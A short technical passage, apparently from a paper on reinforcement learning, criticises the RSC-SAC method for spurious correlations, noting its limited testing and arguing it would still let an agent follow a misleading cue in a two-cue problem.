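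Swapping components can break real causal links as well as misleading ones, and Ding and colleagues tested the method only on states with few dimensions. Their model also excludes the two-cue problem, because $U$ affects the reward directly in that problem. If a designer applied RSC-SAC there, the learned model would predict the reward from $X^1$. When RSC-SAC replaced $X^1$ with its opposite, the best action under the model's predictions would change too, so the agent would keep following $X^1$.
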